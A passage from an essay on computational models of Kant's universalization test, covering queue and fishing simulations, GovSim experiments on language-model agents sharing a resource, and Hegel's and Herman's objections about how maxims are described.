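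*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) distinguishes two ways to make such a problem smaller. One can reduce its *breadth*, the number of separate individuals plus the number of influences among them, or its *depth*, the number of steps one looks ahead. If each of the eight agents can affect each of the others, there are 8 individuals and 56 influences, for a breadth of 64. An observer who thinks only of "the queue-jumper" and "the crowd" has two units and three influences (one in each direction between them, and the crowd's influence on itself), for a breadth of 5. The problem is then much smaller, but someone who treats the crowd as a single unit can't imagine half of it going to a different well.

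Reducing depth seems to work well for board games. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 238 people to predict how new games would turn out before playing them. A model that looked only one move ahead and simulated about six games per prediction explained 81% of the variation in people's answers, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the data. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65% and took about 700 times as long.

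The agents in the queue plan a complete route but ignore what the others are trying to achieve, whereas the simulated board-game players look one move ahead and consider how it would block their opponent. *How do People Universalize?*, a 2026 follow-up to the queue study, compares several combinations of planning and social reasoning with people's judgments. It varies how far the imagined queue-jumpers plan, from fast and flat rules to more exhaustive search, and how they reason about each other. The abstract gives no results, so it is still unclear which combination is closest to what people do.

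People may also decide whether simulation is worth the effort. *Resource-rational moral judgment* tested the prediction that people reason more carefully when more is at stake. It varied the stakes in two dilemmas and reports results consistent with the prediction. If this applies to queues, people might not simulate at all when cutting in line would delay somebody by ten seconds.

### How clever are the imagined queue-jumpers?

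The 2026 study uses *level-k reasoning*, an idea from game theory, to vary how the agents reason about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about what the others will do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. In experiments, people usually stop after a few steps, according to a Berlin School of Economics article on research by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler.

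The level can determine the verdict. Suppose eight people are in line 4 steps from a well, and an unused well is 10 steps away. Each well serves one person at a time, and filling a bucket takes 3 steps. If everyone stays in line, the first person has water after 7 steps and the last after 28, and the eight times total 140 steps. Now suppose everyone feels free to leave and decides where to go before setting off.

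| Who the eight people are | Where they go | Total steps | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All level 0 | The near well | 140 | The same |
| All level 1 | The far well | 188 | 48 worse |
| All level 2 | The near well | 140 | The same |
| Half level 0, half level 1 | Four to each well | 116 | 24 better |

Level-1 people expect a crowd at the near well, so they all walk to the far one and find the crowd there. Level-2 people foresee this and stay near. A mixed group does best, because people who reason differently spread out. Every row uses the same map and criterion, but there is only one row in which a universalization model would object to leaving the line.

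The agents in the 2023 study don't fit neatly into this table, because they plan again at every step. They never predict where anyone will go, but they can turn around when they find the near well blocked. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that real people do better, since they can anticipate each other's paths and steer around one another.

Giving the agents that ability would make the model more lenient. Suppose the people on the narrow path to the single well knew to let those with full buckets out before going in. If they all felt free to leave the line, they would soon form another one, and hardly anyone would lose time. In the invented example, universalizability would rise from −4 to about 0, and the predicted judgment of the agent who cuts in would rise from −8 to +8, even though the act and its actual effects would be the same. To predict disapproval, the modeller would have to assume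 that people would rush in without thinking ahead, or give more weight to an actual effect, such as the five places the others lost.

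## Can language models forecast what would happen if everyone acted alike?

Kwon and colleagues could simulate a rush for the water because their game had a map and fixed rules of movement. Nobody has a map like that for loans or ambulance sirens. But the training data for language models includes a huge amount of text about both, so instead of entering a premise about trust by hand, a programmer might ask a model what would happen if every borrower lied.

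A language model can do three different jobs in a universalization program:

- It can extract features. From a story about a lake, it picks out how many people want the new hook and how many users the lake can sustain, and passes these numbers to a separate model, such as Levine and colleagues' equation.
- It can forecast the universalized world, for example by estimating how many fish would be left if everyone who wants the hook used it.
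- It can give the verdict directly, by answering whether John may use the hook.

A language model can supply the missing world model only if it can forecast what would happen if everyone acted alike. A correct moral verdict isn't good evidence that it can, because a model can learn from its training data that people disapprove of overfishing without being able to predict what happens to the fish. The main studies of universalization in language models use a simulation called GovSim, and their results depend heavily on one sentence in the prompt.

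### The sentence in the prompt

*Theory of Scene* (2026), a paper on coordination between language models, uses GovSim but leaves out its "universalization hint" on the grounds that the hint would "hand the agent, from outside, the reasoning" that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the simulation and the hint. Five agents, all run by the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. The prompt gives each agent the goal of maximizing its own long-run income.

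If the lake has h tons and the agents catch x tons in total, the stock recovers fully when 2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2. With a full lake, the agents can catch 50 tons, or 10 tons each. Catching slightly more every month will empty the lake. If each agent tries to catch 11 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then to 70 and 30, and in the fourth month they catch the rest.

To test universalization, Piatti and colleagues added a statement to each agent's memory. In the fishing scenario, the statement was "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", where F is the sustainable limit, which the simulation calculates and inserts into the prompt.

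The sentence already describes what happens if everyone exceeds the limit, so the language model doesn't have to universalize or forecast the result. It only has to work out what that result means for its own catch. F is a supplied premise, like Singh's convention of trust, except that a program recalculates it each month.

The paper's definition of the limit is slightly confusing, because its formula gives the total for the group (50 tons with a full lake), while the sentence should give the limit for each agent (10 tons). A warning that used 50 would have been true but useless to an agent. The prompt printed for the river scenario uses 10, so the agents probably received the right number.

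### What the sentence changed

Without the sentence, most of the 15 language models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53% of its runs across the three scenarios. Adding the sentence increased survival by an average of 4 months, excluding two cases that already lasted all 12. Each agent also collected 29 more units, or 24% of the possible maximum.

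Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per setting instead of five, and added some newer models. The table shows the average number of months the lake lasted without and with the sentence.

| Language model | Piatti and colleagues | Curvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
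| Mistral-7B | 1 → 4.4 | 1 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 8 | 2 → 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 2 → 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 12 → 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested | 1 → 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not tested | 12 → 12 |

The main result holds up well. (Curvo and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the sentence, but their tables show the improvement given here.) GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case. Without the sentence, its five agents each took 20 tons in the first month, a fair split that emptied the lake. With the sentence, they each took 10 tons every month for a year.

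GPT-4o's results suggest that the sentence works by telling agents the safe limit. This is simpler than supposing that agents become more considerate after thinking about everyone else. GPT-4o kept the fish population alive for 12 months with or without the sentence, but in the original study the sentence raised each agent's catch over the year from about 71 tons to 117. Curvo and colleagues found nearly the same increase, from 71 to 116. Without the sentence, GPT-4o caught about 6 tons a month when 10 was safe, and with the sentence it caught almost 10. A moral reminder would hardly make an agent fish more, but learning the exact limit would help both greedy and overcautious agents.

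Having the number wasn't always enough to prevent collapse. With the sentence, Llama-3-70B survived for 12 months in every run of the fishing and river scenarios, but its pasture still collapsed in the first month of every run. In the published results, excluding the same two cases, the sentence increased average survival by about 6 months in the fishing scenario, 4 in the pasture scenario and 3 in the river scenario. The arithmetic is identical in all three, so the differences must come from how the language models handled the wording or the setting. The pasture sentence is badly worded, since it seems to equate any number of flocks above F with "10 hectares of grass".

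van Erven et al. (2025), in another replication titled *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tried universalization prompts with different levels of abstraction. They found that older models benefited significantly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the constraints were only implicit. They also found that models trained for reasoning did better in this environment than general-purpose models of similar size. This is more relevant to forecasting than the original result, because an agent that does well without being given the limit has to get it from somewhere. But it could still choose a cautious catch without working out what would happen if everyone did the same.

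### Can the models work out the limit themselves?

Piatti and colleagues also tested some of the necessary skills outside the simulation. In one test, they described the state of the resource to a language model, told it to assume that everyone would harvest the same amount, and asked for the sustainable limit. This tests little besides forecasting, because the question has a correct answer and the model doesn't have to decide how much to take. Another test left out the assumption, so the model had to form its own belief about what the others would do. Each test had 150 problems with automatically generated numbers.

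Scores on both tests were strongly related to how long the same models survived in GovSim, accounting for 76% of the variation in survival time when the prompt included the assumption about equal harvests and 82% when it didn't. Two tests of other skills accounted for 69% and 92%. A model that is good at one kind of reasoning is usually good at others, so these correlations can't show whether better forecasting in particular, rather than general ability, made the agents more sustainable.

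In an example from Curvo and colleagues, an agent seems to make the forecast without help. They put agents run by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on the same lake, without the universalization sentence. After a GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent warned it that the lake couldn't recover fast enough if they all started catching more, and proposed the correct limit of 10 tons each. The other agent agreed to catch 10 tons the next month if everyone else did the same. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted the full 12 months in every run.

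This is only one conversation, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Shared lakes and pastures are also textbook examples of overuse, so the agent may have been repeating a familiar lesson. It still had to get the number right for this lake. DeepSeek-V3's average catch without the sentence was 119.4 tons out of a possible 120.

Surviving isn't proof of a good forecast either. Curvo and colleagues designed a scenario, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the lake, in which housemates have to remove trash, a burden to whoever does it, before the house becomes unlivable. Llama-2-13B and GPT-4o-mini, which emptied the lake in a month, kept the house livable for all 12 months. The researchers suggest that the models may treat losses differently from gains, as people do. Another possibility is that these models tend to choose large numbers, which would empty the lake and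 keep the house livable without any prediction.

Asking models to forecast consequences may help even when researchers don't give them a forecast. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they explicitly considered future consequences than when they made short-sighted decisions.

The language models in the two GovSim studies with detailed results all date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems may do better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports results for newer models in a variant of GovSim. In one of its games, with extended thinking turned on, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10.2 with GPT-5.4 Mini and 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. The variant's rules differ from the original's, so these results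 can't be compared directly with the older scores to measure progress. They suggest that managing a shared resource is still not trivial for some recent models.

### Extracting features and giving verdicts

The earliest of these studies, *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin et al., 2022), collected 148 short stories about whether someone may break a rule and compared language models' verdicts with people's. It scored the models by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and reaches 100 for a perfect match. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 53.94, and Delphi++, a version of a model trained specifically on moral judgments, scored 58.27.

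Jin and colleagues then had InstructGPT answer intermediate questions before giving its verdict, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. This method, MoralCoT, scored 64.47. The questions about consequences covered only the single act and did not include "What if everyone did that?", which is one of the things people seem to consider when they judge queue-jumping. Jin and colleagues scored the intermediate answers about purposes, gains and losses separately from the verdicts, and the same approach would work for a universalized forecast.

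In 2023, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum proposed using language models only to extract features, with a separate model making the moral judgment. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) takes a similar approach with COMETH, a system that combines features from a language model with clusters learned from human data. The paper also asked language models directly to judge six kinds of action, using five prompts and three possible answers. Their average agreement with people was generally 0.44 to 0.46. If that figure is the share of matching answers, random guessing would score 0.33. Llama 8B often failed to give one of the three permitted answers, while Qwen 80B was much more stable. The paper recommends structured systems like COMETH for better accuracy and consistency.

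COMETH's division of labour would also suit the cognitive model well, although COMETH itself doesn't universalize. For Levine and colleagues' fishing stories, a language model would only have to find the numbers in the text and put them into the equation, and anyone could check whether it had copied them correctly.

Nobody supplies these numbers for a real fishing town. If a programmer asks a language model how many people would use the hook if they felt free to, or how many hooks the lake could take, the answer is an estimate, even if the program stores it as a "feature". Storing it that way could make an unreliable forecast look like a fact from the story, so the program should at least record which numbers came from the text and which the language model estimated.

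### Scoring the forecast by itself

A good test would have the language model write down its forecast before it decides, then score the forecast and the decision separately. Forecasts are easy to score in GovSim. If the lake has h tons and each of the five agents catches c tons, next month's stock is the smaller of 100 and 2(h − 5c), unless the lake collapses. An agent planning to catch 12 tons from a full lake should therefore predict a stock of 80 tons next month if everyone does the same.

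Researchers could also vary what the agent receives. A few additions to the ordinary prompt would separate effects that the original sentence combines:

| Addition to the prompt | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| A request to predict the stock if everyone caught what the agent plans to catch | Whether the agent can make the forecast and use it |
| "Your sustainable share is 10 tons", with no mention of everyone | Whether the number alone produces the improvement |
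| The original sentence, with F = 10 | Whether mentioning everyone adds anything to the number |
| The original sentence, with F = 20 | Whether the agent checks a forecast or just follows it |

The false limit of 20 tons would be particularly informative, because an agent that relied on it would help to empty the lake in the first month, while one that did the arithmetic would notice the mistake.

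Forecasts and verdicts should be scored separately because two language models can reach equally accurate verdicts in different ways. Suppose two models each judge 100 cases and get 78 verdicts right. The first forecasts correctly in 80 cases, and its verdict is right in 72 of those but only 6 of the other 20. The second forecasts correctly in 50 cases, and its verdict is right in 39 of those and 39 of the other 50. The first model's verdicts seem to depend on its forecasts, so better forecasts would probably improve them. The second model's verdicts are equally accurate whether its forecasts are right or wrong, which suggests that it reaches them some other way.

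A fish population that doubles every month is very easy to forecast, since the answer takes one line of arithmetic. The 39 queue maps would be harder. A language model could predict how much time everyone would gain or lose by leaving the line, and researchers could compare its answers with the simulation and with people's forecasts. They could also replace the simulated scores in Kwon and colleagues' regression with the model's predictions, to see whether those predict people's moral judgments equally well.

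Trust is an even harder case, because nobody has observed a world in which every borrower lies. A language model's prediction that lending would stop is weak evidence of skill, since Kant's argument appears in many textbooks and the model may only be repeating it. Researchers could instead test the model on less famous cases in which a habit did spread, after the model's training data ended. For example, if ambulance crews in some city began using sirens on routine trips, researchers could give the model a description of the city from before the change, ask how many drivers would still pull over, and compare its answer with the number who did.

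## Does the test add anything to the facts and descriptions it is given?

Hegel thought that Kant's test has no content of its own. If he was right, a program that universalizes a maxim only returns the moral assumptions somebody gave it. Using a language model to forecast the universalized world, even perfectly, would not answer this objection.

### What is contradictory about a world without deposits?

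In *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law*, Hegel discusses Kant's example of a man who wants to be richer and has been left something for safekeeping. Nobody can prove he received this deposit. Kant says that a law allowing people to deny such deposits would destroy itself, because nobody would make deposits any more. Hegel asks what is contradictory about a world without deposits. Such a world may conflict with other things people want or need, but he thinks a purely formal test must not rely on those.

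In Hegel's view, such a test can only produce tautologies. If there is property, people have to treat it as property. If there is no property, nobody may claim anything as his own. Both statements are consistent, so the test can't settle whether there should be property at all, and somebody has to decide that before the test begins. Hegel adds that Kant himself thought it absurd to look for a general test of truth that ignores what a statement is about. Hegel thinks it just as absurd to look for a general test of duty that ignores what a maxim is about.

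He later extended the argument to murder in *Hegel’s Philosophy of Right*. He writes that the absence of property is no more contradictory than the absence of a particular family or nation, or the death of the whole human race. Theft and murder become contradictory only if we have already established that property and life ought to exist and be respected, because "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something".

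Hegel also argued that the test rejects good maxims. If everyone helped the poor, either nobody would be poor any more or everybody would be, and in both cases the helping would end. Nobody could then follow the maxim, so it fails the test. He made the same argument about defending one's country against its enemies.

### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard can agree that a world without deposits is consistent. On the practical reading, that world contradicts the purpose of the man who wants to keep the deposit. He can get rich by denying deposits only if people make them, so he relies on the practice while willing a world without it. Nobody has to assume that deposits are good, because his own purpose is the "something" that Hegel asked for.

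This works for anyone who needs the practice he is abusing, but not for someone who wants to get rid of it. Suppose a revolutionary denies having received deposits because he hopes to destroy the banks. If everyone with his aim did the same, the banks would collapse, and he would have what he wanted. The test therefore forbids a greedy man to deny one deposit but permits the revolutionary to do it, although the revolutionary is trying to do far more damage. A Kantian could say that the test judges maxims and isn't meant to justify institutions, but then Hegel is right that it can't show there should be deposits.

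The reply also helps less with contradictions in the will, because the content comes from whoever lists the purposes that every rational agent shares.

Whether a program would let Hegel's donor give to the poor depends on how it defines success. She seems to pass on the practical reading, because she wants poverty to end and in the universalized world it has ended. But by Singh's definition, her gift isn't effective if everyone else's gifts would end poverty without it, so giving to the poor fails the test. Olson's logic would also reject her maxim if a programmer entered the plausible facts that somebody else wants to help the same family and that a gift lifts a family out of poverty only if nobody else's gift has already done so. The equation in Levine and colleagues avoids the problem because it compares only how well things go, and they go better when everyone who would like to help does.

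### Change a fact and keep the test

One can use a computational model to examine Hegel's complaint by changing one input at a time. Facts are the easiest inputs to change.

Without the convention of trust, the intended version of Singh's proof doesn't prohibit lying. If we instead assume the opposite convention, that people go on believing a statement even when everybody lies about it, the liar's goal is achievable in the universalized world, and the same axiom gives no reason to forbid the lie.

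The fishing case works the same way. When ten people want the hook and the invented lake can sustain seven users, removing the threshold raises the universalization model's probability of approval from 0.12 to 0.73. It also raised participants' approval in the experiment.

So the verdicts depend on the facts. That alone is a weak objection, because any sensible way of judging acts gives different answers about different situations. Hegel makes the more specific objection that the premises must already include a moral claim, such as that people should respect property.

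We can check this by asking whether the wrongdoer could accept the premise. A thief who accepted Hegel's premise about property would already be admitting that he shouldn't steal. But a committed liar can accept the convention of trust, since it only predicts what people will believe, and he can use it to decide when to lie. The premise that a lake collapses above seven users is equally neutral.

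Some other inputs already contain moral judgments. The utility curve, for example, includes a decision about whose welfare counts. In the tour-boat story, if the curve measured only John's profits, the test would permit him to use the oil that kills the fish, and John might well prefer that curve. Hegel's complaint is fair about the choice of curve, but not about the collapse of trust.

### Keep the facts and change the test

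If the facts alone determined the verdict, a program would reach the same verdict whichever test it applied. Levine and colleagues' outcome-based model is easy to compare with the universalization model because both use the same curve. The table gives each model's probability of approval when ten people want the hook and nobody is using it yet.

| | Universalization | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
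| Lake that can sustain seven users | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Lake with no threshold | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Disapproval appears only when there is a threshold and the model universalizes. Universalization does not affect the shape of the curve, but it makes the model evaluate the hypothetical world with ten users instead of one, which is enough to reverse the verdict here.

The same comparison is harder to make for false promises, because a lender who never gets her money back has lost something. A program that evaluates only actual effects might forbid the lie because of that loss, without using the premise about trust. To see what universalization adds, we need a lie that hurts nobody. Suppose a guest wants to leave a dull party and falsely tells his host that he has to catch a train. The host believes him and isn't offended, so an outcome-based program would permit the lie. But if every bored guest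 said this, hosts would stop believing it, and guests could no longer use it to leave politely. A program using the practical reading would therefore forbid the lie on the same facts.

Sometimes the check shows that universalization adds nothing. A single robbery already leaves someone worse off, so both models count it against the robber. In Olson's published proof about the false promise, the contradiction remains even without the universal law.

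Neither check can show that the hypothetical world *ought* to count. John knows that the other nine fishermen won't use the hook, and he may reasonably ask why he should care what would happen if they did. None of the models derives an answer. Singh and Olson enter Kant's law as an axiom, while Levine and colleagues claim only that some people judge this way. The rule that connects failure in an imagined world to a prohibition in this one is therefore a moral premise that everyone who uses these models has to supply. But the premise is the same for every act, so it isn't the kind of case-by-case assumption that Hegel had in mind.

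Hegel's conclusion that Kant's test can justify any wrong or immoral conduct doesn't hold if somebody fixes the facts and the act's description beforehand. We can check the supposed facts against the world, but the description is harder to settle because several descriptions of the same act can all be true.

### One act, three descriptions

Suppose a man named John Doe is short of money and gets a loan by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. In his town, 10,000 people who are short of money ask for loans. Three of them are named John Doe, and about 200 currently don't repay. Lenders charge 10 euros in interest on each 100-euro loan, so they break even if about 909 borrowers don't repay. The numbers are invented.

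| What John Doe does | Borrowers who don't repay if everyone does it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone short of money makes a false promise to get a loan | 10,000 | Fails |
| Someone named John Doe, who is short of money, makes a false promise to get a loan | About 200 | Passes |
| Someone short of money says a sentence to a lender to get a loan | About 200 | Passes |

The facts, the test and the act are the same in every row. In the second row, only the three John Does have to lie, and the lenders hardly notice. In the third row, everyone says what they would have said anyway, because honest borrowers also say sentences to lenders.

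The second row is an example of *tailoring*, which means adding details to a maxim until it passes. In a similar example from Singh, a liar who wants money includes in his maxim that his name is John Doe. The maxim passes although it shouldn't, and Singh counts the difficulty of choosing relevant circumstances as a limitation of the system.

This maxim would fail the test in Singh's own formalization if the intended argument about lying worked. The formalization treats the circumstances as a fixed sentence about one man, so everybody would lie whenever that man's name is John Doe. This blocks the trick, but it also blocks circumstances that should count. Suppose a driver crosses a junction when her light is green, in order to get home. If we universalize her maxim in the same way, everybody crosses whenever her light is green, including the drivers who have a red light. Nobody gets home,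 so crossing on green fails the test.

The third row leaves out too much rather than adding too much. In a more serious example from Olson, Karli murders Jan to get a job but describes this, truthfully, as destroying a collection of cells. Under the corresponding universal law, everyone who wants a job destroys some collection of cells, which people do whenever they wash their hands. This law doesn't require anyone to die, so it doesn't threaten Karli's new job, and her maxim may pass.

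A narrow description can also make an innocent maxim fail. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of playing tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are in church and the courts are free. Suppose 60 people would like to play singles for an hour a week on two courts. At ten on Sunday, there is room for four. If all 60 turn up then, the courts are no longer free and the plan fails. But if the maxim is to play whenever the courts are free, and they are open 70 hours a week, there are 280 places and everybody can play.

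The cognitive model has the same problem, because the number of people it counts depends on the description. Restricting the rule about the hook to people named John, or to a single date, can raise the probability of approval from 0.12 to 0.73, and nothing in the model favours the broader rule.

### Testing the underlying principle

The philosopher Onora O'Neill suggests that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific intentions. If I make coffee for a visitor, my maxim may be to make visitors welcome. I would have made tea if she had preferred it, so coffee isn't part of the maxim.

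This deals with several of the bad descriptions and doesn't seem to require moral judgment, because we only have to ask what the person would have done if some detail had been different. John Doe would have lied even if his name were Peter Smith, so the description can leave out his name. The tennis player would have chosen another hour if the courts were free then, so it can also leave out ten o'clock on Sunday. Karli wouldn't have been satisfied with destroying cells if that had left Jan alive, so the description of Karli's act has to include killing. Hooker and Kim's requirement that a plan be as general as the agent's real reasons works in much the same way.

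The false promise is a harder case. John Doe's promise would have got him the loan even if he had been able to keep it, so its falsity also seems not to belong in his principle. His principle might then be to promise repayment whenever he is short of money, whether or not he can repay. Suppose everyone in town acts on this principle, and those who can repay do. The principle fails the test if 3,000 of the 10,000 borrowers can't repay, because lending stops, but it passes if only 500 can't, because lenders keep lending.

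But most people would say that John Doe's lie is equally wrong in both towns. To get that verdict, someone has to insist that the description include his knowledge that he can't repay. The lie would stay in the maxim if his real purpose were to have money without paying it back. That may be true of some swindlers, but a desperate man might sincerely wish he could repay.

### Knowing what to notice

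Herman responds by accepting that people need some moral knowledge before they can apply Kant's test. She says that as they grow up they learn *rules of moral salience*, which identify the features of a situation that call for moral attention. Someone who has learned these rules notices that a promise is false or that a blow will injure somebody, and doesn't describe the promise as just a sentence or the blow as just a movement of the arm.

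This brings moral judgment back in, since the rules precede the test rather than result from it. A program would need something like a list of features that it must never omit from a description, including deception, injury and death. Such a list looks a lot like the moral axioms Olson wanted to do without.

Requiring that an injury be mentioned is different from prohibiting it. The program would have to include the fact that Olson's surgeon cuts a patient, but the surgeon's maxim would still pass. The list only determines what the test examines, so universalization still has to produce the verdict. A program built this way would depend on moral judgment, but its verdicts would not merely repeat that judgment.

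### What the modellers propose

Olson replaces names in a maxim with variables and leaves out circumstances. Replacing names is mechanical, so it requires no moral judgment. It removes "John Doe" if the programmer wrote it as the name of a particular person, but it doesn't remove the property of *being named John Doe*, because it changes only the names of individuals. Someone could still put that property into the maxim's purpose.

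Leaving out circumstances is also mechanical, but it is too crude. Without them, the driver at the junction can will only to cross in order to get home. If everybody who wants to get home crosses, whatever the colour of the light, there will be a crash. The programmer could define "crossing on green" as a single action, but that makes the circumstance part of the action. Olson recognizes that context matters in moral reasoning and intends to look for a safe way to include it.

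Much like Herman's rules, Singh's rules of thumb for "moral closeness" would need somebody to decide which circumstances are morally close to an act. Singh's other suggestion, learning from data how to write maxims, would hide this decision without removing it. A program that learns from maxims people have written also learns which details those people thought were important, and it can pick up their prejudices, such as those about marriage. Herman's rules would at least be written down, so others could object to them.

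Levine and colleagues don't offer a remedy, but they draw a comparison with inferring a rule from a single example. A modeller could develop that comparison by assuming that simpler rules are more probable. The program would then rank "everybody may use the hook" above "everybody named John may use the hook" because the first rule is simpler, without making any moral judgment.

However, simplicity can't settle every case. Suppose two of the ten fishermen who want the hook would go hungry without it, and they propose a rule that hungry fishermen may use it. Two others are noblemen who believe that restrictions are for commoners, and they propose a rule that noblemen may use it. The rules are equally simple. Each allows two users on a lake that can sustain seven, so with the curve used above, the model gives both a 0.73 probability of approval. If the curve also took hunger into account, the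 model would give the first rule a higher probability than the second, but it would still permit the second.

Asking about the fishermen's real reasons doesn't help either. The hungry men wouldn't use the hook if they had enough to eat, and the noblemen sincerely wouldn't use it if they were commoners, so hunger and rank both stay in the maxims. But most people would accept an exemption for the hungry and reject one for the nobility. Since the lake would have plenty of fish under either rule, the objection to the noblemen must come from a judgment about which differences between people can justify treating them differently.
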